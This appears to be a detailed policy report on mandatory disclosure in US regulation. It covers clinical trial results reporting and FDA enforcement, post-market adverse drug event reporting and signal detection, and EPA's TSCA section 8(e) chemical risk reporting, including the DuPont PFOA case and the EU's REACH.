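In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the registry. The Good Men Project mentions another analysis in which as many as 59% missed the deadline. A trial that reports two years late counts toward the 59% but not the 29.6%. During those two years, doctors have to choose treatments without its results, just as they would if it never reported.

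A trial registry shows which results are missing, but not why. Till Bruckner, a scientist at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, told The Good Men Project that listed companies have an incentive to hide unfavourable findings, but that other results are simply overlooked. Universities, hospitals and individual doctors also run trials and can break the rules too.

When a sponsor fails to post trial results, FDA can begin with a preliminary letter that gives the sponsor about 30 days to comply. If the results are still missing, it can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which starts another 30-day period. It considers a fine only after that period ends. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day that the violation continues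 after the second period. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year after the second period could owe about $3.66 million. According to FDA, sponsors also risk losing grant funding and facing an injunction or criminal prosecution.

In practice, the agency has hardly used these powers. In July 2026, FDA's list of enforcement actions showed eight notices, the earliest from 2021, and no fines against the recipients. Two of the notices went to doctors and one to a foundation, rather than to companies. Turner and colleagues, drawing on an independent tracker, wrote in 2022 that uncollected fines had passed $5 billion, which is the amount the government could have demanded but never tried to collect.

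The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs the tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The institute says it monitors compliance with the law because the FDA does not do so publicly. The registry is open to everyone, so an academic group has been able to take on part of the regulator's work.

FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March, it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed a quality check. The reminders asked for voluntary compliance and came before any formal step. Nicholas DeVito, a researcher at the Bennett Institute, welcomed them and told The Good Men Project that letting sponsors know might scare enough of them into reporting. In October, FDA sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance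 letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). That brings the total to at least ten, which is small compared with the thousands of trials covered by the March reminders.

Publishing the preliminary letters could put more pressure on sponsors. The campaign group UAEM petitioned FDA to post them online, arguing that public attention might make enforcement more effective, as FDA (2024) recounted in its reply. Posting the letters also costs the agency much less than a penalty case.

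Companies comply better with studies that FDA has asked for after approving a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported in July 2026 that companies had completed such studies for nearly nine out of ten of the drugs, and that the vast majority of the results were public, in the registry or elsewhere. These companies have a drug on the market, and FDA is waiting for a particular answer. A sponsor that has abandoned a product faces neither pressure, which may be one reason general compliance is lower.

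### Is registration more than paperwork?

A company can register a trial, file its results tables late and still publish a misleading article, which is what most doctors will read. The 2022 study by Turner and colleagues is a good test of whether registries do more than produce forms, because it measured what journals printed rather than whether sponsors had filed the right entries.

The study repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. FDA judged half of these trials positive, about the same share as before, so any change in the journals came from how companies and editors reported the trials, not from better results. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They accurately reported the results of seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs.

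Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that presented their combined result as positive. The article used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. It reported the disappointing results of the separate trials on the fifth page of the results section. Both trials had registry numbers, but the company still published a misleading account of them.

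Exaggeration of the drugs' benefit also declined. For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in FDA's files, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. As a share of the effect in FDA's files, the gap shrank less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs also had a weaker effect. The gap disappeared when only the doses that FDA had clearly approved were counted, but those doses did well in trials, so companies had fewer poor results to hide.

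Turner and colleagues' list of trials also allows a rough check on whether registration made a difference. Eight of the 15 trials that FDA did not judge positive have a registry number. All eight were published in a journal, six of them with an accurate account. Six of the seven trials without a registry number were never published in one. Registration may not explain the difference, because five of those six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, and the trials without a number may be older. A registry number also does not prove that the company registered the trial before it knew the result.

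Turner and colleagues thought it reasonable to credit the new rules with a major role in the improvement, but accepted that lawsuits, critical research and public rankings of drug companies might have produced much of it even without them. The 2017 rule can hardly be responsible, since FDA had approved the last of the four drugs in 2013, and fines cannot be, since FDA had not imposed any. If rules did change companies' behaviour, the most likely reasons are that journals threatened to refuse articles and that outsiders might notice a missing trial.

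The evidence therefore suggests that registration is more than paperwork, although it comes from a few drugs of one type. Turner and colleagues cite studies that found improvement in other fields, but one of these, on treatments for depression, found that proper registration and reporting were still very rare. There is also less evidence about safety than about benefits. The same group had earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often gave accounts of serious adverse events that were incomplete and did not match the FDA's information. Their 2022 study did not examine whether this had improved.

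Turner and colleagues also recommend that journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its result. Under a system called Registered Reports, a journal reviews the study's question and method in advance and makes a preliminary decision on that basis alone. The editor then has no reason to reject the article if the result is disappointing. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered or required Registered Reports, but few major medical journals had adopted them.

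### Publishing rejection letters

A regulator can also publish what it knows. When FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Investors and doctors used to rely largely on the company's own account of the letter, which could be more favorable than the letter itself. In July 2025, FDA published more than 200 of these letters, with some commercial details blacked out.

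BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* quotes Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who said that companies can no longer easily misrepresent FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug, because the letter would contradict them. Other analysts told BioSpace that companies had become more forthcoming about rejections. These are analysts' impressions rather than a before-and-after count of press releases, but they fit the economic theory that disclosure works best when others can check a firm's claims.

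Industry lawyers have challenged the practice. RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors* reports that Eva Temkin of the law firm Arnold & Porter argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. Supporters of publication want to make the disclosures work better, and in August 2026 RAPS reported on a paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* that proposed further steps to do so.

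FDA began publishing the letters as part of a transparency campaign under then-commissioner Marty Makary, but the policy has proved fragile. The agency stopped releasing letters in real time in April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. On 2 October, FDA issued a transparency plan that named the letters as one of its five subjects (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap*, 2026). Less than six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency seemed to have paused the disclosures.

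## Reporting harm after sale: drug side effects

Even if companies published every trial, doctors would miss some side effects, because trials enrol too few people to reveal rare ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients took it in trials. The chance that at least one of them suffered liver failure is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 100 cases, but most of the doctors involved will have seen only one, so somebody has to bring the cases together.

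In the United States, only manufacturers have a general duty to report drug side effects after sale. They must tell FDA about each serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of hearing of it. Doctors and patients, who usually see the harm first, may report it to FDA or the manufacturer, but no federal rule requires them to.

### From the patient to the public database

The federal definition of a serious event in the eCFR covers death, immediate risk of death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects. It also covers important medical events that may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, such as convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay. If a woman has a convulsion at home after starting a new arthritis drug, the event probably counts as serious even if her doctor treats her without sending her to hospital. An event is life-threatening only if it put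 the patient at immediate risk of death as it happened, so a mild allergic reaction does not qualify merely because a worse one could have killed the patient.

The convulsion is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it from how the drug works. An event can also be unexpected because it is more specific than what the label lists. For example, if the label lists only strokes, an inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected.

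The doctor may decide not to report the convulsion. *Could chiropractors screen for adverse drug events in the community* reports that FDA encourages patients to take the form for MedWatch, its voluntary reporting service, to their doctor, who can add details from the medical record. But FDA also tells patients that the doctor doesn't have to fill it in. Most people who do report go to the manufacturer. In an interview for *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), Paul Ma of the University of Minnesota said that roughly 30,000 of 640,000 reports went directly to FDA in 2013.

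If the doctor telephones the manufacturer, the 15 days start with the call. The company prepares an individual case safety report, which identifies the patient by a code and gives her age, sex, weight, dose, treatment dates and other medicines. The report also records whether the convulsions stopped when she came off the drug and whether they returned when she took it again, which is some of the best evidence about causation available from a single case. The company must then investigate and forward anything new within another 15 days. If it cannot learn more, it must keep a record of its attempts.

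FDA stores the report in a database that uses a standard medical dictionary, so analysts can count similar cases together. It also publishes a version that does not identify the patient. A 2007 law directs the agency to screen the database regularly and post a quarterly list of possible new risks. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's appearance on the list means FDA is evaluating a risk, not that it has confirmed one. Depending on what it finds, FDA may require a new warning on the label or gather more data.

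### How many reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study could be used to compare the adverse reactions that researchers found by searching intensively with those reported to a local, regional or national system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

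Doctors did not reliably report serious reactions either. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%.

A regulator cannot use these figures to work out how many cases lie behind the reports on a given drug. Thirty reports represent about 170 cases if 82% of reactions go unreported, but 1,500 if 98% do. The review also combined studies with very different methods, and researchers who search harder for mild reactions will tend to find more that nobody reported. Its studies are at least 20 years old, and Hazell and Shakir called for research on whether newer methods, such as internet reporting, would help.

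The review also did not measure how much the missing reports affected decisions about drugs. For a rare and striking reaction, a few reports may be enough to signal a problem. If doctors reported only 6% of the 100 liver failures in the earlier example, FDA would still receive six reports of liver failure in otherwise healthy patients, which would be hard to dismiss.

Whether doctors report side effects seems to depend a lot on what they know and believe about the reporting system. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a 2009 review that had found a strong relationship between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

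### How often manufacturers report late

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, investigated whether manufacturers meet the 15-day deadline by examining 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events that companies sent to FDA between 2004 and June 2014. Companies sent 9.94% of these reports late, including reports of more than 40,000 deaths, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*.

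About 12% of reports of deaths missed the deadline, compared with about 10% of other reports. The relative gap was wider for long delays, with almost 6% of reports of deaths taking more than 90 days, against 4% of the rest. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had told the company and whether the report was on paper.

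*Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA* (Karaca-Mandic, 2015) suggests that companies may delay reports because they want to verify an event first, especially a death. But the rule lets a company report what it has been told and send corrections later, so verification is a weak justification for a three-month delay.

The study could not detect reports that companies never sent, and it relied on the companies' own dates of receipt. A company that records a later date, or classifies a serious event as minor, appears to have complied. FDA had sent companies warning letters about both practices, so the true share of late or missing reports is probably above 10%. The study did not establish why companies were late or whether the delays harmed patients.

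Hazell and Shakir's 94% is an estimate of the share of reactions that never reached a reporting system, while Ma and colleagues' 10% covers only reports that eventually arrived. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that legal duties work far better than voluntary reporting. Manufacturers also depend on doctors and patients to report reactions, because the legal duty does not begin until someone tells the company.

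Enforcement was weak, as it was for trial results. Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published the study, said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but this would hurt patients who need the drug as well as the company, so the threat is not very credible for a late report. Ma and his colleagues suggested stronger enforcement, or encouraging doctors and patients to report directly to FDA.

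### Why a count of reports is not a rate

To find out how often a drug causes a reaction, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and how many of them had the reaction. A database of reports includes only some of the people who had the reaction and doesn't show how many took the drug. The following invented example compares two equally dangerous drugs.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
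| Reports of the reaction | 500 | 100 |
| People who took the drug | 5 million | 200,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 1 | 5 |
| Share of cases that someone reported | 2% | 10% |
| Actual cases | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual cases per 10,000 users | 50 | 50 |

Drug A has more reported side effects than drug B. Drug B has five times as many reports per user, but only because doctors reported a larger share of its cases, perhaps because it was new or in the news. Sales and prescription records can give a rough number of users. The share of cases reported is much harder to estimate, and without it the true rate of side effects remains unknown.

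Duplicate reports further complicate the count. A patient, her pharmacist and her doctor may each report the same convulsion, and FDA has to recognise that the three reports describe one event.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts partly avoid the missing number of users by comparing reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that name a particular reaction, divided by the share of reports on all other drugs that name it. Suppose the database contains these reports:

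| | Reports naming the reaction | Reports naming only other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reaction appears in 20 of the 200 reports on the drug (10%) and in 100 of the 10,000 reports on all other drugs (1%), so the ratio is 10. If doctors reported half as many of each of the drug's side effects, the percentages and the ratio would stay the same. General under-reporting therefore affects this ratio less than it affects a simple count.

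A ratio of 10 is treated as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not mean that the drug's users are ten times as likely to suffer the reaction, because publicity alone can produce the same ratio. Suppose FDA had received 182 reports on the drug and two of them named the reaction, a share of 1.1%, which is almost the same as for other drugs. If a television programme then prompted 18 more patients to report the reaction, the total would be 20 out of 200 and the ratio would rise to 10, although the drug was no more dangerous than before.

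The ratio also depends on a drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused a common rash and doctors sent in 800 reports of it, the reaction being studied would appear in 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2. The illness that a drug treats can mislead analysts too. Reports on a diabetes drug often mention complications of diabetes, whether or not the drug contributed to them.

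To establish a cause, investigators read the individual cases, look for a biological explanation and compare users with similar people who did not take the drug. They can begin sooner if reports arrive promptly. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* calculated when signals would have appeared if every report had reached the FDA 15 days after the reaction began. For severe muscle breakdown with the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, the proportional reporting ratio would have given a signal within about a month of the drug's release, rather than after five to seven months. Manufacturers could not have achieved all of this improvement by reporting on time, because their 15-day deadline starts only when they learn of the reaction.

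### Rofecoxib and common illnesses

The harm from rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999, was harder for a reporting system to detect, because the drug increased the risk of an illness that many of its users might have suffered anyway. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after APPROVe, a trial of whether it prevented colon polyps. Patients on rofecoxib had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with about 0.8 on placebo. An earlier trial, VIGOR, had found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen. But that trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart.

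A doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect an arthritis drug. Even if doctors did report such cases, the signal would be weak. Suppose that heart attacks appear in 2% of reports on other drugs and in 20 of the 1,000 reports on a new painkiller. If the painkiller then leads to 20 more reports of heart attacks, the share rises to 40 out of 1,020. The proportional reporting ratio, which divides this share by the share for other drugs, is then just under 2. If the 20 additional reports are instead of a liver disease that appears in only one in 10,000 reports on other drugs, the ratio is about 196.

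The same number of injured patients can therefore produce an obvious signal or one that analysts might attribute to chance or publicity. This weakness is serious because a drug that doubles the risk of a common illness can harm far more people than one that causes a rare disease. At the rates in APPROVe, rofecoxib caused roughly seven additional events for every 1,000 patient-years, whereas liver failure affected one user in 10,000 in the example at the start of this section.

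### What active surveillance adds

In active surveillance, researchers look for harm among everyone who took a drug, instead of waiting for reports. An English scheme used prescription records to identify patients who had received selected new drugs, then sent their doctors questionnaires about what had happened to the patients. Doctors could record a heart attack even if they did not suspect the drug, and the researchers knew how many patients had taken it and for how long.

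Electronic health and insurance records let researchers do this on a much larger scale. At the rates in APPROVe, records covering 100,000 patient-years on rofecoxib would contain about 1,500 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, compared with about 800 in the same number of patient-years for similar patients not taking it. Researchers could find this difference without any doctor having to link an event to the drug or fill in a form. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health plan, and found more serious heart disease among people taking rofecoxib than among those taking a similar painkiller, celecoxib.

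The 2007 law that made companies publish trial results also required FDA to build a national system for active surveillance. In that system, called Sentinel, insurers and health organisations keep their own records and run FDA's queries on them, so the agency can compare large groups of patients without collecting their medical files.

Finding similar patients to compare is difficult. Doctors may prescribe a new drug to people who are already sicker, and insurance records often leave out smoking or aspirin bought without a prescription. Researchers also generally have to decide which illness to look for. Reports from doctors remain useful partly because a doctor can notice something that nobody thought to search for.

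Even large studies of common illnesses can leave regulators uncertain. Andrews recounts that the FDA severely restricted the diabetes drug Avandia in 2010, after research linked it to some 47,000 heart attacks, strokes and heart failures. In 2013 the agency concluded that the drug did not increase heart risk and lifted the restrictions.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, FDA began publishing side-effect reports on drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources) daily instead of quarterly. TechTarget's *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics* noted that the change did not extend to vaccines or medical devices. In March 2026, FDA launched a single system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was meant to bring real-time publication to all FDA-regulated products by the end of May. The system also makes the reports easier for outsiders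 to search and chart.

Releasing reports quickly, before anyone has checked them, can do harm. Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026) warned that people might stop using an important medicine because of unverified reports of deaths, even if it had caused none of them. FDA displays warnings about the limits of the data, but readers can still mistake a chart comparing reports for two drugs for a comparison of their risks.

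Other changes affect what companies send. FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), guidance published in March, clarifies how companies should handle information from social media, market research and patient support programmes. From 1 October 2026, FDA will also require companies that transmit reports directly from their own databases to use a new electronic format. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) explains that this format records whether each event was serious, rather than whether the case as a whole was. A report of a rash and a heart attack, for example, can show which of them was serious.

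None of these changes requires doctors to report, so they do little about the largest gap in the system. Yet FDA may soon depend more on what it learns after approval. In February 2026, its leaders announced that it would by default require one clinical trial, rather than two, to approve a drug. They denied that this would compromise safety. But in the KFF Health News article *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School said it would put a lot of pressure on the system for checking drugs after approval.

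FDA can order a company to study a drug further once it is on sale, but KFF Health News found hundreds of such studies listed as delayed. When FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it required a further safety study of 300 patients to measure risks including liver damage. By autumn 2025, the study had enrolled 21 patients, and FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

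## A duty to report without a duty to test: industrial chemicals

EPA has had much weaker powers to require testing of industrial chemicals than FDA has to require drug trials. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to report evidence that a chemical was dangerous, but it did not generally require them to test for it.

### What section 8(e) requires

Section 8(e) of the act applies to companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical. A company that "obtains" information suggesting a substantial risk must report it, even if someone else did the research. The duty continues until the company reports or actually knows that EPA has adequate information from another source.

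Evidence of pollution has to meet a higher standard than evidence that a chemical causes cancer or birth defects. Under EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), a company has to report finding a chemical in a river only if the chemical is known to cause serious harm, its spread is wide and previously unsuspected, and people or wildlife have had significant exposure or are likely to.

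EPA's 30-day deadline, which was 15 days until 2003, does not apply to pollution. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, companies should report an emergency immediately by telephone and other contamination within 90 days. They need not report information that is already published.

An employee may find a risk that managers would prefer not to report. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, EPA's policy says a company's internal procedure must require the company to tell employees whether it passed their findings to the agency. If it did not, it must also tell them that the law protects their right to report directly.

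EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its paperwork justification, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. It now expects about 552 submissions a year from 35 companies. Most reports consist of toxicity tests, and nearly all come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford testing. EPA describes the burden on most small firms as "effectively zero", but this also means that it learns very little from them about their chemicals.

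EPA estimates that a submission takes about 50 hours and costs roughly $5,000, so preparing the report is unlikely to be the main reason a firm stays silent. Toxicity tests can cost far more, and a bad result can drive customers away. A firm that never tests avoids both the expense and the risk without breaking section 8(e), which is the problem the economic model of discouraged testing predicts.

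EPA screens the notices it receives to decide which chemicals need a closer look. Many companies have told the agency that their findings led them to warn workers, change labels, alter their manufacturing or stop production. EPA does not count these changes, so it is hard to know how often a notice leads to one.

### New chemicals without test results

A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. It must include any test results it has, but the 1976 act did not require it to do any testing. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA's scientists often had to predict toxicity from tests of similar chemicals.

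Older chemicals received even less scrutiny. About 62,000 were already on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and their makers did not have to submit them for review. EPA could require tests on a particular chemical, but it first had to write a regulation and show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and many people might be exposed. The missing tests would often have supplied the evidence of risk that EPA needed. By 2005, according to the same audit, EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

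### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The DuPont case tested whether section 8(e) worked when a company did have evidence. From 1951, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA stays in the human body for years.

A 1981 DuPont study of pregnant workers and their babies produced the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus, according to EPA's memorandum on the settlement. Nathaniel Rich reported in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016) that DuPont began the study after its supplier 3M told it of birth defects in rats, and that two of the seven babies had eye defects. Seven births are too few to show that PFOA caused the defects, but section 8(e) does not require proof of causation.

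By 1987, DuPont also understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. In 1997, EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's hazardous waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the 1981 study.

EPA learned of these findings from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people whose water might be contaminated. The lawsuit gave him access to company documents, and he sent copies to EPA in March 2001, almost 20 years after the study of pregnant workers. In 2004 he sent blood results from twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an estimated average of about 5 in the general population.

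DuPont said that it had already submitted similar animal data to EPA and that the 1981 results merely confirmed them. But animal data could not replace the 1981 results, because EPA had no other human evidence that PFOA reached the fetus. When DuPont later delivered 41 boxes of documents, EPA found that it already had most of the information, although three rat studies from 1997 were new to it and reportable.

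EPA eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont settled in December 2005, committing $6.25 million to environmental projects and paying a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

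The penalty was still small compared with what the law appeared to allow. The maximum fine was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 a day afterwards, so EPA calculated a theoretical maximum of $183.8 million for the 1981 study alone. EPA settled the whole case for less than 6% of that amount because DuPont had two plausible defences. DuPont could argue that its silence had not "directly disrupted" EPA's work, in which case EPA's penalty policy would have divided the daily fine by 30. It could also argue that a five-year time limit ruled out some or all of the penalty.

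| How a judge might have ruled on the 1981 study | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EPA wins on both points | $183.8 million |
| The time limit excludes days more than five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins on both points | About $0.55 million |
| The time limit rules out the whole claim | Nothing |

EPA expected to win on both points, but no judge had ever imposed the maximum daily penalty under section 8(e). A time limit is a particular problem for a reporting law, because a company that hides a finding until the limit passes may escape punishment for hiding it.

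Whether the penalty exceeded DuPont's gains depends on which gains one counts. Using its existing methods for reporting offences, EPA concluded that the economic benefit of the main violations was much less than the penalty. Rich found that the $16.5 million total was less than 2% of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. EPA's comparison probably understates the gain, because DuPont may also have avoided regulation and lawsuits by staying silent, though nobody can know how much sooner EPA would have acted. Rich's comparison may overstate the gain, because DuPont could have reported the study in 1981 and continued to sell Teflon.

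Lawsuits eventually cost the company far more. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, the company that took over the plant, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle claims by some 3,550 residents. But that money compensated residents for alleged injuries, and they might have had strong claims even if DuPont had reported on time.

The EPA case may have encouraged other companies to report. EPA said that section 8(e) notices and other useful submissions had increased significantly since it filed its complaint in July 2004, but it gave no figures, and publicity about PFOA could also explain the increase. Information from the settlement also helped EPA justify later orders on drinking water near the plant. EPA designated PFOA a hazardous substance in 2024, which lets it order the companies responsible to clean it up. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in August 2026, according to National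 Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*.

### Penalty relief for old findings

A company that has hidden a study for years has a good reason to keep hiding it, because reporting it means admitting a violation. In 1991, EPA tried to solve this problem with a compliance audit programme. Companies that agreed to search their files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study if it covered effects in humans and $6,000 if it did not, up to a total of $1 million.

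The cap encouraged companies to be thorough. A company with only animal studies would reach it after 167 and could submit the rest without further penalty. If it submitted 500, it would pay an average of $2,000 each, less than a tenth of the ordinary maximum fine for a single day. By 1996, 123 companies had reached settlements. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies, which gave EPA a lot of information but also showed how badly section 8(e) had worked in its first 15 years.

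DuPont took part and settled past section 8(e) violations under the programme in October 1996. Although the programme's penalties were small and predictable, DuPont did not submit the 1981 study, which contained the finding EPA later considered the most serious. EPA received the study only when Bilott sent it.

The programme also weakened EPA's case over the drinking water. EPA had announced and revised the terms over several years, and DuPont argued that EPA had waived penalties for unreported contamination. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together. EPA agreed to seek penalties on this count only for 1992 to 1996, which reduced the starting figure to about $1 million, and recognised that it might recover nothing. An amnesty therefore has to specify exactly which violations it forgives. It also has to look like a one-time offer, because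 firms that expect another can wait.

EPA's audit policy, which dates from 1995, offers permanent relief for violations of environmental law in general. To qualify, a company must normally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If it found the violation through a systematic audit and meets the other conditions, EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, EPA reduces that part by 75%. EPA can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

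Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves, and that these companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The lighter scrutiny therefore seemed justified. But companies that choose to report themselves may already be the most committed to improving, so the study cannot show that an amnesty would improve a company that wants to hide something.

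Fear of enforcement also seems to encourage self-reporting. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that self-reported violations under the audit policy tended to be minor, often involving paperwork. The policy may therefore be better at correcting routine mistakes than at uncovering a withheld study like the one on PFOA.

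### Asking for tests or requiring them

An amnesty can only reveal studies that already exist. In 1998, EPA looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. The public had no results from any of six basic kinds of test for 43% of these chemicals, and a full set of results for only 7%.

EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge with the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry's trade associations, rather than trying to order the missing tests one regulation at a time. Companies volunteered to "sponsor" a chemical, which meant publishing the data they had and filling any gaps in the basic set. They sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, about 1,400 of them directly and the others through a similar international effort.

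That was far more than EPA had achieved by regulation, but companies could decline, and some chemicals had no sponsor. EPA proposed to require tests on 37 of these in 2000, and completed a rule covering 17 of them in 2006. The threat of regulation was therefore real, but EPA was slow to carry it out. The Challenge also covered only basic screening, not long cancer studies, and it left out thousands of chemicals that companies sold in smaller amounts.

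The European Union made testing a condition of sale. The central rule of its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), unless an exemption applies. The required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A substance in the lowest band may need only a few laboratory tests, while one in the highest may need animal studies of effects on reproduction and development.

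Under REACH, a company cannot sell a substance without data on it, so it no longer benefits from remaining ignorant. The requirements increase with tonnage, so the most expensive tests apply to the most widely used substances. This partly answers the economists' objection that compulsory tests can cost more than they are worth. But tonnage is a crude measure of danger, and a toxic substance sold in small amounts may not undergo the tests that would reveal its toxicity.

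By the last main registration deadline, in May 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. When a company registers a substance, ECHA checks that the file is complete, but not that the science is adequate. In 2018 it examined 286 files more closely and found that 211, or 74%, lacked important safety information. ECHA chooses many of the files it checks because it suspects a problem, so this percentage can't be applied to all files. Still, the findings show that a company could keep selling a substance for years on the basis of a poor file.

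One common weakness is read-across, in which a company predicts the effects of its substance from tests on a similar one. This can reduce animal testing and save money, but regulators learn little if the company cannot show that the substances behave alike. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of files in each tonnage band, and the EU has since raised the minimum to 20%.

| | High Production Volume Challenge | REACH |
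|---|---|---|
| Chemicals covered | Made or imported in the US at a million pounds a year or more | Made or imported at one tonne a year or more per company, with exemptions |
| What companies supplied | Basic screening data on more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals | Files on about 21,500 substances by 2018, with more data at higher tonnages |
| Consequence of supplying nothing | Possible test rule years later | No right to sell |
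| Main weakness | Companies could decline | Companies could submit inadequate files |

### The 2016 reform and the PFAS reporting rule

Congress revised TSCA in 2016. EPA can now order tests without first writing a regulation, and it must rule on the safety of each new chemical before production begins. Previously, a company could usually start production if EPA took no action within the review period. Congress still did not adopt the European rule that every new chemical needs a minimum set of tests.

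According to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), EPA had not used its power to order tests since October 2024 and was unlikely to use it again before companies had submitted existing health studies under a separate rule. EPA has postponed the deadline for submitting those studies to May 2027.

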